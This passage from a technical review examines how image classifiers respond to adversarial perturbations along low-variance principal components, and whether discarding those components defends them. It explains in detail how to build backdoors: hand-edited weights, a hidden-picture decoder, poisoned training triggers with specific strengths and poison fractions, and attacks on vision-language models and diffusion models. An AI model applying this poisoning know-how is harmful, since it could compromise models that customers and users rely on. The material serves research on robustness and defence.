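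| Components | Number | Standard deviation of the data | Sensitivity (weight) | Share of energy | Share of change in score | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 2.6 | 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.015 |
| Middle | 640 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 21% | 61% | 0.13 |
| Lowest | 2,412 | 0.029 | 0.05 | 79% | 38% | 1.4 |

The lowest components hold most of the perturbation's energy only because there are so many of them. The classifier is least sensitive to each one, and together they produce well under half of the change in score. But relative to the variation in clean images, the perturbation is by far the largest in these components. After whitening, it raises the variance of an image's coefficients in that group from about 1 to 2.85. If the data were Gaussian, this variance would fluctuate by only about 3% from one clean image to the next, so the perturbed image would be easy to detect.

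Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were much shorter, with a mean length of 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. If the perturbation in the example is shortened to that length, the shares in the table stay the same, but the variance in the lowest group rises by only 1%, which is less than the normal fluctuation. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an average length of 0.43 for an iterative attack with similar settings. At that length, the variance in the lowest group rises by 7%, which would often be noticeable.

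The two results on CIFAR-10 can therefore both be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured relative size, which was large partly because their perturbations were long. The two teams also used different networks and statistics, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Neither result shows that either network was especially sensitive along the last components.

### How the shortest perturbations divide

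Attacks that look for the shortest perturbation are more informative about sensitivity. In the doctoral thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) used a version of DeepFool to move 10,000 images per network to the decision boundary. The networks were fairly small convolutional networks, three for each of four training tasks: CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, CIFAR-10 without it, SVHN, and CINIC-10, a larger collection of photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. For each task, Mouton chose the networks with the best, median and worst test accuracy.

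Mouton expressed each perturbation in principal components and divided the components into the same three groups as in the table, which account for about 70%, 29% and 1% of the variance. The top components made up roughly 1% of the perturbation or less. The middle components contributed the most individually. The lowest components each contributed little, but together they made up 40% to 80% of the perturbation, depending on the task and the network.

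Mouton calculated these percentages by dividing each image's coefficients by the largest one and adding up the absolute values, so the percentages are not shares of energy (squared length). Adding absolute values gives more weight to many small coefficients than adding squares would. For example, if one coefficient is 10 and a hundred others are 1, the hundred account for 91% of the absolute total but only half of the energy. The lowest components' share of the energy is therefore probably smaller than the reported 40% to 80%.

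Mouton concludes that adversarial perturbations avoid the directions of highest variance, but there are so few of these that a random perturbation would also have little of its length there. Comparing the middle and low-variance components is more informative, because a random perturbation would contribute equally to each. The measured perturbations contributed more to a typical middle component than to a typical low-variance one, so they tended away from the directions in which the data vary least.

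A separate test by Mouton supports the same conclusion. Mouton confined DeepFool to ten consecutive principal components at a time, on two sets of networks, one trained on CIFAR-10. Beyond about the thousandth component, the mean distance to the decision boundary increased, and DeepFool had trouble reaching the boundary within the permitted range of pixel values.

This also explains an apparent conflict with the results of Xiao and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 attacks did more damage along the first 500 components than along the last 500. Their first 500 included many of the middle components, where Mouton's perturbations were concentrated, as well as the top ones. The two rankings are only roughly comparable because Xiao and colleagues computed components separately for each class. Still, both results suggest that the most sensitive directions on CIFAR-10 lie between the very top and the bottom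 of the ranking.

Mouton found that the distance to the decision boundary predicted a network's test accuracy much better when measured within the leading principal components than when unrestricted. On a benchmark for predicting accuracy, this restriction raised the average score from 5.7 to 28.1. The result agrees with the earlier finding that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially generalisation.

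### Rankings of other things

Several studies that report on "components" or "bottom directions" rank something other than the directions of a dataset, so their findings do not directly apply to low-variance input directions.

Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, computed principal components separately for each image, treating its rows as the data points, so a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph has 224 components. Starting with all the components, they removed the lowest-variance ones first, rebuilt the image from the rest, and recorded when the network's prediction first changed and its confidence at that point.

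The experiment covered three networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG19) and three attacks (DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and one that changes a few pixels at a time), with 100 adversarial images for each pairing of network and attack. Clean and adversarial images formed different clusters. A simple classifier trained on one pairing could tell them apart in other pairings with an average accuracy of 93.36%.

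This does not necessarily show that adversarial labels depend on weak components, because DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack often stop just past the boundary, where almost any alteration of the image could undo their effect. Adding clean images that lie equally close to a boundary to the experiment would test this explanation. Also, a component that is weak within one photograph may be a direction in which the dataset varies a great deal. For example, the rows in a picture of a clear sky hardly differ, but pictures of skies, forests and faces differ widely from one another.

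Panda and Roy (2019), in *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked directions by the variance of a network's internal activations. In the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, clean and adversarial images looked alike on about the first ten components and separated on later ones. They infer that adversarial images strongly emphasise low-variance components. But their plots mainly show the size of a shift relative to the spread of clean activations, so a shift that is easy to see on a low-variance component could be hidden on a leading one.

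Tanay and colleagues found such shifts hard to produce in higher layers. The two findings are compatible because a first convolutional layer computes little more than weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can control its activations much more directly than those of higher layers.

A third ranking uses the weights. Any weight matrix W can be written as UDVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix D holds the singular values. The layer multiplies the length of an input along a column of V by the corresponding singular value, so it suppresses inputs along the bottom singular directions most.

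In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied singular directions in Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, three models that answer questions about images. They attacked 100 ImageNet pictures with an existing method that pushes the internal representations away from their clean values without using singular directions. In two of the linear maps inside each feed-forward block, the attacked representations had more of their energy in the bottom ten singular directions than the clean ones did. They found no such increase in the attention layers.

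They then built an attack that moves representations towards the bottom directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced the word overlap between the clean and attacked descriptions by a further 30% to 98% relative to the strongest existing attack. On Gemma 3, the gain was at most 3%. Aiming at the top directions instead did little damage to Qwen2.5-VL, so the bottom directions seem to matter for this attack.

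Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the difference between models to the number of nearly suppressed directions, and state that Qwen2.5-VL has the highest proportion. Their counts do not support this. They counted layers, not directions, and included a layer if its smallest singular value fell below a threshold. LLaVA-1.5 has a higher proportion of such layers than Qwen2.5-VL at every threshold where the two differ, yet their attack gained much less on LLaVA-1.5, at most 19%.

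Input variance and a layer's singular values can rank the same directions in opposite orders. Suppose a layer's inputs have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and the layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. The first axis has the higher variance but the smaller singular value. Both outputs have a standard deviation of 1, so the layer whitens its input.

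The proposed mechanisms are also nearly opposite. A tilted classifier amplifies a small step along a low-variance direction into a large effect, whereas the attack on the vision-language models moves a representation into directions that the next layer suppresses, so less of the image's content gets through. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not measure how much clean activations vary along the bottom directions, so their result doesn't favour either account of low-variance directions in the input.

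### Distance to the boundary along frequency bands

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured sensitivity more directly. They confined DeepFool to a chosen subspace and recorded the length of the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They call this length the margin, and a small margin means high sensitivity.

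The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where the two classes differed along a single direction and the other 99 contained only noise. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers, trained on 10,000 examples, classified every test example correctly. Its median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 when the perturbation could combine all 99 others, and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace of those 99. The network responded mainly to the one direction that predicted the label.

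The noise directions had a standard deviation of 1, so every training example helped correct any weight the network had placed on them. The experiment therefore shows that variation along a direction does not make a network sensitive to it if the direction carries no information, but it does not show what happens along directions in which the data do not vary.

For photographs, they used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. In natural images, these patterns approximate the principal components, and the finest ones usually have the least variance. A LeNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had small margins along coarse patterns and large ones along fine patterns. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even. This fits the modest difference Xiao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 between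 the two ends of the ranking, and suggests that results from CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to other datasets.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that relies on the same pattern. The attacker sees only the model's final label and cannot compute gradients. To measure the classifier's sensitivity to each frequency, Liu, Zhang and colleagues divided 1,000 ImageNet pictures into small blocks, added noise to one frequency at a time, and recorded how much the loss rose. They then correlated this sensitivity with how much each frequency varies across the blocks of clean images.

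| Channel | ViT-B-32 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Blue difference | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Red difference | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

For ViT-B-32, a transformer, sensitivity rose with variance in all three channels, whereas one would expect it to fall if networks were most sensitive where images hardly vary. Liu and colleagues describe the correlation as strong for ResNet-50 too, but that network shows no correlation in the brightness channel, and all three networks were far more sensitive to brightness than to colour. Their test also uses random noise, which may miss a direction that only a carefully chosen perturbation would exploit.

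The pattern still helps the attacker. Liu and colleagues start their search with noise whose variance at each frequency matches that of the image under attack. Against ResNet-50, this noise reached the decision boundary at an average length of 28.9, compared with 49.4 for ordinary Gaussian noise. These starting perturbations are much longer than finished ones, so they do not show where the shortest perturbations lie.

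Frequency matters, possibly because the data contain more information at coarse scales or because the network's architecture favours coarse patterns. To separate these explanations, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the coarse and fine frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the fine patterns, though not as an exact mirror image. The sensitivity must therefore depend largely on the data. But the swap moved the variance and the class information together, so it does not show which of the two the margins depend on.

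Their most direct test of idle sensitivity used CIFAR-10. They removed all but the coarsest quarter of the frequencies from the training images, so that the data had no variance along the removed frequencies, and trained a DenseNet-121 on them. It reached 89.7% accuracy on the test set. Its margins along the removed frequencies were much larger than those of a network trained on the original images. They should have stayed small if networks kept a strong response in directions that training never corrects. The margins also grew when they took a network already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on the filtered images for a few epochs at a low learning rate.

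This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the idle-sensitivity account, at least for this kind of network. It also suggests that the ordinary network used the fine frequencies to classify, as the feature account predicts. Together with the artificial data, it indicates that networks become sensitive along directions that carry information about the label, whether or not the data vary much along them.

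The result does not contradict the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, which applies only to fully connected networks, where each first-layer neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional filter, as in DenseNet-121, takes in one small patch at a time and uses the same few weights across the whole image. Neighbouring pixels still differ within the patches of a filtered image, so training can change every weight in the filter, including those that determine its response to fine patterns. This probably explains how a few more epochs of training could remove a sensitivity the network already had.

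Measuring one band at a time could still miss some leftover sensitivity. Suppose a network's gradient were spread evenly over the 2,304 directions that the filter emptied. A band of 64 of them would contain only a sixth of the gradient's length, so an attacker confined to that band would need a step six times as long as an attacker who could use all 2,304. Mouton's lowest components similarly contribute little individually but add up to a large part of the whole perturbation. An attack confined to all the emptied directions would measure their combined effect.

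## Attacks built on low-variance components

An attacker who can alter a network's weights or training data can create sensitivity instead of relying on what ordinary training leaves behind. Tanay and colleagues tried both methods in 2018, and their work is still the most direct demonstration that low-variance directions can carry an attack. Several later attacks use other kinds of components, such as those of a single image or a learned representation.

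### Rewiring a network by hand

Tanay and colleagues' simplest case was a linear classifier that separates MNIST 3s from 7s. As they tilted it further along the last principal component of the digits, its test error stayed at 2.0% while the perturbation needed to make it classify a 3 as a 7 shrank. In a network that classifies all ten digits, they added a chain of units that carries the value of the top-left pixel to the score for 0. That pixel is black in every digit, so the added units have no effect unless someone brightens it.

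SVHN photographs have no pixel that is black in every image, so the attack on SVHN used principal components instead. The network had four fully connected layers and classified 92.0% of test images correctly. The attack rewrote the first-layer weight matrix in terms of the principal components of the images and of the layer's outputs, so that each entry gave how strongly one image component drives one output component. It then changed 32 entries to make the 32 image components with the least variance drive the 32 output components with the most.

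A step along the last image component now moved the layer's leading output component 40 times as far. As in boundary tilting, test accuracy was unchanged, at 92.0%. But over 1,000 test images, the median length of the perturbation needed to produce a chosen wrong label fell from 1.5 to 0.067. With 256 levels per colour value, that is a drop from about 7 levels per value to 0.3.

Tanay and colleagues made the edit by hand, so it shows only that such a network can exist. The unedited network was fairly robust, since some of the perturbed images that fooled it looked like the target digit even to a person. However, Tanay and colleagues had trained it with strong weight decay. By the formula given earlier for weights that receive no other updates, that much decay would shrink leftover initial weights to about 5% of their original size or less. The unedited network is therefore weak evidence about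 the robustness of networks trained with milder decay.

In practice, a dishonest supplier could sell the edited model, and a customer who checked only its test accuracy would find nothing wrong.

### A layer that decodes hidden pictures

Tanay and colleagues then applied the same edit to the identity map, which returns every image unchanged. They called the result a steganogram decoder, after steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. It leaves ordinary CIFAR-10 images almost unchanged but turns a specially prepared image into a different picture.

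The hidden image is stored in the last principal components of the visible one. Suppose the leading component has a coefficient of 3 in the visible image and 12 in the hidden one. The difference of 9 is divided by 450, and the result, 0.02, is stored in the last component of the prepared image, where it is too small to notice. The decoder multiplies 0.02 by 450 and adds the result to 3, which gives 12. Other pairs of components work the same way, with somewhat different factors. In the strongest version, the decoder replaced the leading 1,024 of the 3,072 components, and its output was visually indistinguishable from the hidden image.

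A classifier placed behind the decoder has the same weakness, because it receives the hidden picture while a person looking at the input sees the visible one. Like the SVHN edit, this proves only that a vulnerable system can exist. It also shows that the last components can hold a recognisable picture, which is far more information than the single bit a backdoor trigger has to convey.

### Training a network to respond

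In their third experiment, Tanay and colleagues let training set the weights instead of editing them directly. They used a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network whose early filters cover too few pixels at a time for the SVHN edit to work well. Trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, it reached 95.2% accuracy.

One experiment used five trigger patterns, made by projecting CIFAR-100 pictures of apples onto the principal components that account for the last 0.5% of the variance in CIFAR-10. For each pattern, a network was trained on a mixture of clean images and images with the pattern added, and was taught to give the latter a target label.

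The attacker sets the trigger's strength from the clean data. Let q be the value for which 99% of clean images have a coefficient along the trigger pattern between −q and q. The trigger adds 3q to this coefficient, so nearly all triggered images fall between 2q and 4q and the two groups barely overlap.

When half the training data carried the trigger, clean accuracy averaged 94.9%, a loss of 0.3 percentage points. The attack remained effective when 1% or 0.1% of all the training data was poisoned, but weakened sharply at 0.01%. In a training set of 50,000 images, 0.1% is 50 images and 0.01% is 5.

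If the clean coefficients were Gaussian, 3q would be 7.7 standard deviations, which is within the range of 6 to 19 that Seddik and Seddik's formula gave for a neuron with a learned feature at low poison fractions. Their model has two classes and one neuron, so the agreement is only rough.

Unlike the two edits, this experiment shows that even a convolutional network can learn a low-variance signal during training. The same patterns did not make the network trained on clean data fail, so clean training had left no strong response along these five directions, and the poisoned examples created one. The clean network could still have been sensitive along other directions among the last components.

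Tanay and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks "easily overfit signals in low variance directions". But they did not train networks on high-variance patterns of the same length, so their results do not show that low variance made the trigger easier to learn. Flynn and colleagues provide better evidence for this effect with a ResNet-18 sweep that varied the direction and kept the length fixed.

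The low poison fractions also depend on an attacker who can change the trigger during training. Tanay and colleagues started with a much stronger trigger and weakened it as training went on. Someone who adds a fixed set of images to a public dataset cannot do this, but an attacker could if they ran the training or kept feeding new data to a system that learns continuously, which is the case Tanay and colleagues had in mind.

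### An independent test with a fixed dataset

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested the same kind of trigger without this help. They compared it with a black square in a fixed place, a black square in a random place, and a faint sine wave across the whole image. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using either CIFAR-10 or 4,242 photographs of flowers. Poisoned images replaced 10% of the target class, or about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 2% of the flowers.

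| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine wave | Low-variance trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, NASNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, NASNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| Flowers, NASNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers, NASNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |

The figures are attack success rates, averaged over the possible target classes. The low-variance trigger was the least successful in five of the six rows. After further training on a small clean dataset, its success rate was between 2% and 6% in every row, which is probably close to the rate at which the networks predict the target class by mistake. Compared with that rate, the NASNet backdoors had hardly worked even before the further training.

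These results look much worse for the attacker than those of Tanay and colleagues at a similar poison fraction. Training length may explain part of the difference. Truong and colleagues stopped when accuracy on held-out images no longer improved, after 15 to 27 passes through the data on average, whereas Tanay and colleagues made 200 passes. In a linear model, the weight on a weak trigger initially grows in proportion to the trigger's strength, so a weaker trigger takes longer to learn. Truong and colleagues also never started the network on a stronger version of the trigger.

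Their comparison does not refute the theory that low-variance triggers work at the smallest length, because they matched the triggers roughly by visibility, not by length. A black square of 22 by 22 pixels changes 1,452 colour values. If those values average 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the trigger has a length of about 15, 30 times the length that Flynn and colleagues used. The table does show that an attacker who may use a small but conspicuous patch often has little reason to use a low-variance pattern.

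Truong and colleagues blended the image and the trigger in equal parts. As written, their formula fades the original image by half, which also changes its high-variance components. Their trigger may therefore have been less purely low-variance than its name suggests.

### Perturbations made without a model

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Adversarial Example*, propose an attack for use without access to a model or its training data. It is based on the idea that directions in which images rarely vary may be weak points of any classifier. They explain adversarial examples as steps perpendicular to the tangent plane of the data manifold, the flat surface that best fits the data around a given image. Principal component analysis can estimate these perpendicular directions from data alone, so the attack needs no target model. They report that the resulting images transfer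 between classifiers at least about as well as adversarial images made using a model, and hold up better against defences.

Principal components show the directions in which the data hardly vary, but not the direction in which a classifier's score rises. If perturbations built from low-variance components still work on many networks, that result fits the feature account or the dimpled manifold model better than an explanation based on leftover random weights.

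Showing that low variance is the reason for the transfer would require these perturbations to transfer better than perturbations of the same length along random or high-variance directions. Mouton's measurements cast some doubt on this, because DeepFool needed longer steps to reach the decision boundary along components beyond about the thousandth. But Mouton used one set of components for the whole dataset, while the tangent plane of a curved manifold changes from image to image.

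### Minor components of a single image

Chen and Xu (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition*, hide a trigger in what they call the minor features of an image. Their attack, DEBA, treats each colour channel as a matrix and splits it into a sum of simple layers, ordered from largest to smallest singular value. The first layers contain most of the picture, and the last contain fine detail. DEBA replaces the last layers of each poisoned image with those of a fixed picture of a cat. All poisoned images then share the same faint detail, which the network learns to associate with the target label.

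A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the whole training set poisoned assigned 99.99% of triggered images to the target class. Its clean accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.1% for an unpoisoned network. With 2% poisoned, the attack success rate was still above 95%. Chen and Xu obtained similar results on traffic signs and on two sets of larger photographs.

The layers called "minor" here make up at least half of the total. The attack replaced 16 of the 32 layers in a CIFAR-10 channel, and 26 in a version that works on colour differences instead of red, green and blue.

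A minor layer, like the components that Jere and colleagues computed for single photographs, need not be a low-variance direction of the dataset. A vertical edge fits into a single layer but a diagonal edge needs many, so part of a bold diagonal shape ends up in the minor layers. Much of the cat's residue is fine detail and probably does lie in directions where CIFAR-10 images vary little, but Chen and Xu did not measure this. Their attack also removes each image's own fine detail, and the network may use its absence as a second cue.

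DEBA offers one of the few comparisons with a patch in which the lengths of both triggers are known. The similarities Chen and Xu report between clean and poisoned images convert to an average change per colour value of about 4 levels out of 255 for DEBA and 14 for BadNets, so the DEBA trigger was roughly a third as long. Both attacks succeeded on 99.99% of images, but almost any pattern works with so many poisoned examples. The comparison shows that a longer patch was unnecessary, but not which trigger would be better at equal length.

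### Reduced and learned representations

Other attacks target systems that compress an image before using it. In *Backdoors on Manifold Learning*, Kreza, Koffas and colleagues (2024) put ordinary pixel patches on training images, used autoencoders and UMAP to reduce each image to a few numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers. UMAP is a method that tries to keep similar images close together.

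Even when an autoencoder reduced each MNIST digit to two numbers, an attack that poisoned 5% of the whole dataset succeeded 99% of the time. If the attacker left the labels unchanged, the rate fell to 50%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was only 50% with two numbers per image, but the attack succeeded up to 96% of the time. With 128 numbers, accuracy rose to 68%, and the attack worked with smaller patches and fewer poisoned images. UMAP was harder to attack. With 10% of the MNIST images poisoned and a larger patch, the average success rate was 75%, but it was about 1% when the attacker left the labels unchanged.

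Kreza and colleagues did not choose their patches for low variance, so their results don't show whether low-variance directions suit an attacker. The results do show that variance in the input can differ greatly from variance in a learned feature. A nonlinear encoder can respond so strongly to a few pixels that the patch moves an image far in the reduced space. The edited SVHN layer did something similar with a linear map, connecting the image components that vary least to the output components that vary most. Kreza and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on poisoned images, so it could have learned the patch as part of the data.

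*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The model cuts every image into small squares of 768 numbers and adds the noise to their 48 leading principal components. The attack therefore uses high-variance components, whereas that of Tanay and colleagues uses low-variance ones. It also ranks variance across small squares rather than whole images. Its trigger is a patch in the lower right corner. During training, the attacker replaces the components of a triggered image with those of a chosen target picture and trains the model to produce that picture.

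Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that their attack had a success rate of 94.7% on photographs of faces when 5% of the data was poisoned. The success rate was 62.2% without the part of the training loss that aligns the components. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector caught over 85% of the images poisoned by two older attacks but only 9% of those poisoned by theirs.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the trigger. According to the supplement to *BadRSSD*, the attack also aligns the components of triggered inputs at inference time. If the alignment is complete, the model receives the target's components instead of the original ones, and an unpoisoned model might well produce the target too. The obvious control would be to run a clean model on the same aligned inputs.

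### Rounding, compression and augmentation

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which limits how faint a perturbation can be. Tanay and colleagues don't report testing rounded images. Their median SVHN perturbation changed a typical value by 0.3 of a level. If it had changed every value by exactly that much, rounding would have restored the original image. If the changes followed a Gaussian distribution, rounding would cancel about 90% of them and turn the rest into changes of a full level. This would preserve about 70% of the perturbation's effect along its original direction. An attacker could also triple the perturbation's length to 0.2, which would still change each value by less than one level on average. Rounding therefore rules out the arbitrarily short perturbations that the theory allows, but it probably wouldn't prevent the attack on the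 edited network.

Lossy compression is a more serious obstacle. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is generally larger for fine patterns. Where clean images hardly vary along a pattern, its strength nearly always rounds to zero, and a trigger smaller than half a step leaves it at zero. The low variance that lets an attacker use a small trigger therefore also makes that trigger easy to erase. Along a high-variance pattern, the strengths of different images are spread over many steps, so even a small trigger changes the rounded value for some images.

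At a medium quality setting, JPEG rounds the strength of each brightness wave pattern in steps of 10 to 121 levels. The triggers in the sweep by Flynn and colleagues changed a typical colour value by about two levels. Such a trigger would mostly disappear if it were spread evenly over the wave patterns, although it might survive if it were concentrated in a few.

Experiments with other faint triggers support the same conclusion. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found that many invisible triggers depend on fine detail. Stronger image compression greatly reduced the attacks' success, as did removing high frequencies from triggered test images. Li and colleagues did not select these triggers by variance, and there seems to be no published test of compression on triggers confined to the last principal components. Attackers can also design attacks to withstand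 compression, so it is not a dependable defence. The attack in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lost almost none of its success on CIFAR-10 at JPEG quality settings above 30.

Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that data augmentation, the random shifting, flipping and rotating of training images, may also weaken an attack by obscuring the trigger during training. Fine patterns seem especially vulnerable. Shifting a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels by one pixel reverses its sign, and a rotation that averages neighbouring pixels can blur it away. A convolutional network can learn to recognise a pattern in any position, which would help the trigger survive shifts but not blurring.

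Tanay and colleagues trained their Wide ResNets with flips, shifts and rotations, and the networks still learned the triggers. The researchers do not state whether they added the trigger before or after these augmentations. If they added it afterwards, the augmentations did not alter it, and the result would not carry over to an attacker who can only supply images.

There also appears to be no published direct comparison between a low-variance trigger and a patch of equal length on the same network with the same poison fraction. Flynn and colleagues come closest, using a length of 0.5 both for a corner patch and for principal components on ResNet-18, but in separate experiments. The patch is easier to see, but it should survive rounding and moderate compression much better because it concentrates the same length in 12 colour values.

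## Whether discarding low-variance components protects a classifier

If an attack depends on directions in which images hardly vary, an obvious defence is to remove those directions before classification. Projecting images onto the leading principal components removes every perturbation confined to the other components, whatever the classifier. Researchers disagree about whether this protects against attackers who know of the projection and perturb the components it keeps.

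### Training on the leading components

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defense that runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the training images, keeps the k components with the most variance, and trains a new classifier on the k coefficients of each image. Every test image passes through the same projection, so the whole system computes f(x) = f_aux(Bx), where the rows of the matrix B are the retained components and f_aux is the new classifier.

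They explain the benefit with a linear classifier. To use low-variance components, it must give them large weights, which make it easy to attack along those components. On MNIST, many low-variance components had large weights in their support vector machine, although the first component had the largest. Deleting the low-variance components removes those weights and usually reduces accuracy only slightly, though it can reduce it a lot when a low-variance feature separates the classes.

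Their attacker knew the projection. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is Bᵀ∇f_aux(Bx), which lies entirely in the retained subspace, so the attack wastes none of the perturbation on directions that the projection discards. They limited perturbations by ordinary length (the L2 norm) or by the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm).

| Data and classifier | Components kept | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack and its size | Attack success, before and after |
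|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 80 of 784 | 91.5%, 90.6% | Shortest perturbation, L2, 0.5 | 99%, 20% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 40 of 784 | 97.5%, 96.7% | Carlini and Wagner's, L2, 1.0 | 65%, 30% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 40 of 784 | 97.5%, 96.7% | Fast gradient sign, L∞, 0.11 | 92%, 49% |
| Phone motion sensors, linear | 70 of 561 | 96.7%, 94.4% | Shortest perturbation, L2, 0.5 | 77%, 48% |

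The projection helped the linear MNIST classifier most, raising the perturbation length needed to fool it on half the test images from 0.16 to 0.95. The length needed to fool the network on 90% of images rose only from 1.5 to 2.16. Attackers who did not know of the projection did much worse. At a length of 0.5, they fooled the linear classifier on 2% of images, compared with 20% for attackers who knew.

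Bhagoji and colleagues also tried "anti-whitening", which keeps every component but multiplies its coefficient by λ^(c/2), where λ is the component's variance. This shrinks the low-variance components relative to the others. In a linear classifier with the usual penalty on large weights, the penalty for a weight w on an original component then becomes w²/λ^c instead of w². With c = 2, the MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 97.3%, and a one-step L2 attack of length 1.5 succeeded on 34% of images. The same attack succeeded on 39% after projection onto 40 components and on 72% without a defence. In this test, penalising the use of low-variance components more heavily worked at least as well as deleting them. Whitening corresponds to c = −1, which lowers the relative penalty on those components, and Tanay and Griffin found that it left a linear classifier extremely fragile.

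A projection also leaves the attacker fewer dimensions, which alone might protect the classifier. Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, therefore compared PCA with a random projection and a learned first layer, each with the same number of outputs. They trained fully connected networks with up to four hidden layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. To keep between 75% and 99.9% of the variance, they used 16 to 458 components on MNIST and 2 to 619 on Fashion-MNIST.

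They attacked the whole system, including the projection, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back within the permitted limit. They used 100 steps and ten random starts, with limits of 1 in the L2 norm, 0.1 in the L∞ norm and 10 in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). Their curves show that PCA was more robust than both alternatives in all three norms, and that clean accuracy was similar once the network had hidden layers. Robustness peaked at an intermediate number of components, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST.

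Which directions the defender discards matters, as well as how many. With 103 components on MNIST, PCA keeps 95% of the variance, while a random projection keeps about 13%. Relative to a perturbation of fixed length in the retained subspace, images are therefore about 2.7 times as spread out after PCA as after the random projection.

### Projection only at test time, or only in training

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, defended ordinary pretrained networks without retraining them. They built on a test by Jere and colleagues that removes a single photograph's weakest components until the network's label changes. If a small classifier flags the image as adversarial based on the result, the system adopts the new label.

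On 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18, this recovered the right label for every image altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack. On a VGG-11, it recovered 83%. It was less successful against other attacks, recovering 56% against PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.01 and 38% with a limit of 0.05. Against the one-step fast gradient sign attack, it recovered 28% at 0.03 and 11% at 0.1.

The perfect score is probably due more to the attack than to the components. Carlini and Wagner's method usually stops just past the decision boundary, so the correct label is normally the network's second-ranked one, and picking it restored 96% of the correct labels on ResNet-18. An attacker can set the method to go further past the boundary, and Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew of the defence could bypass it, though they did not test this. The defence can also introduce errors on clean images,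 because any change of label is wrong if the detector has flagged an image that was already classified correctly. Against PGD at 0.05, the simpler of their two detectors was right only 59% of the time.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, did the reverse by projecting the training images but not the test images. An attacker could still use every direction, so the defence works only if training has made the network less sensitive outside the retained components. A stronger version also added random noise to the ten components after the cut-off, with ten times the original data's standard deviation there. The noise is unrelated to the label, so a network that responds to those components does worse in training.

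They ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10 images and averaged the lengths of the shortest adversarial perturbations they could find. They included TRADES, a form of adversarial training, for comparison.

| Training images | DenseNet: test error | DenseNet: mean perturbation | Wide ResNet: test error | Wide ResNet: mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.9% | 0.090 | 9.1% | 0.113 |
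| First 800 components | 7.0% | 0.160 | 9.7% | 0.193 |
| First 800, plus noise | 8.8% | 0.208 | 10.5% | 0.251 |
| First 300 components | 11.7% | 0.256 | 13.8% | 0.308 |
| First 300, plus noise | 16.5% | 0.308 | 19.1% | 0.320 |
| TRADES | 21.2% | 0.664 | 19.4% | 0.725 |

Keeping 800 components made the perturbation nearly 80% longer on DenseNet and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. On the Wide ResNet, the most aggressive version lowered accuracy as much as TRADES did but gave less than half the robustness.

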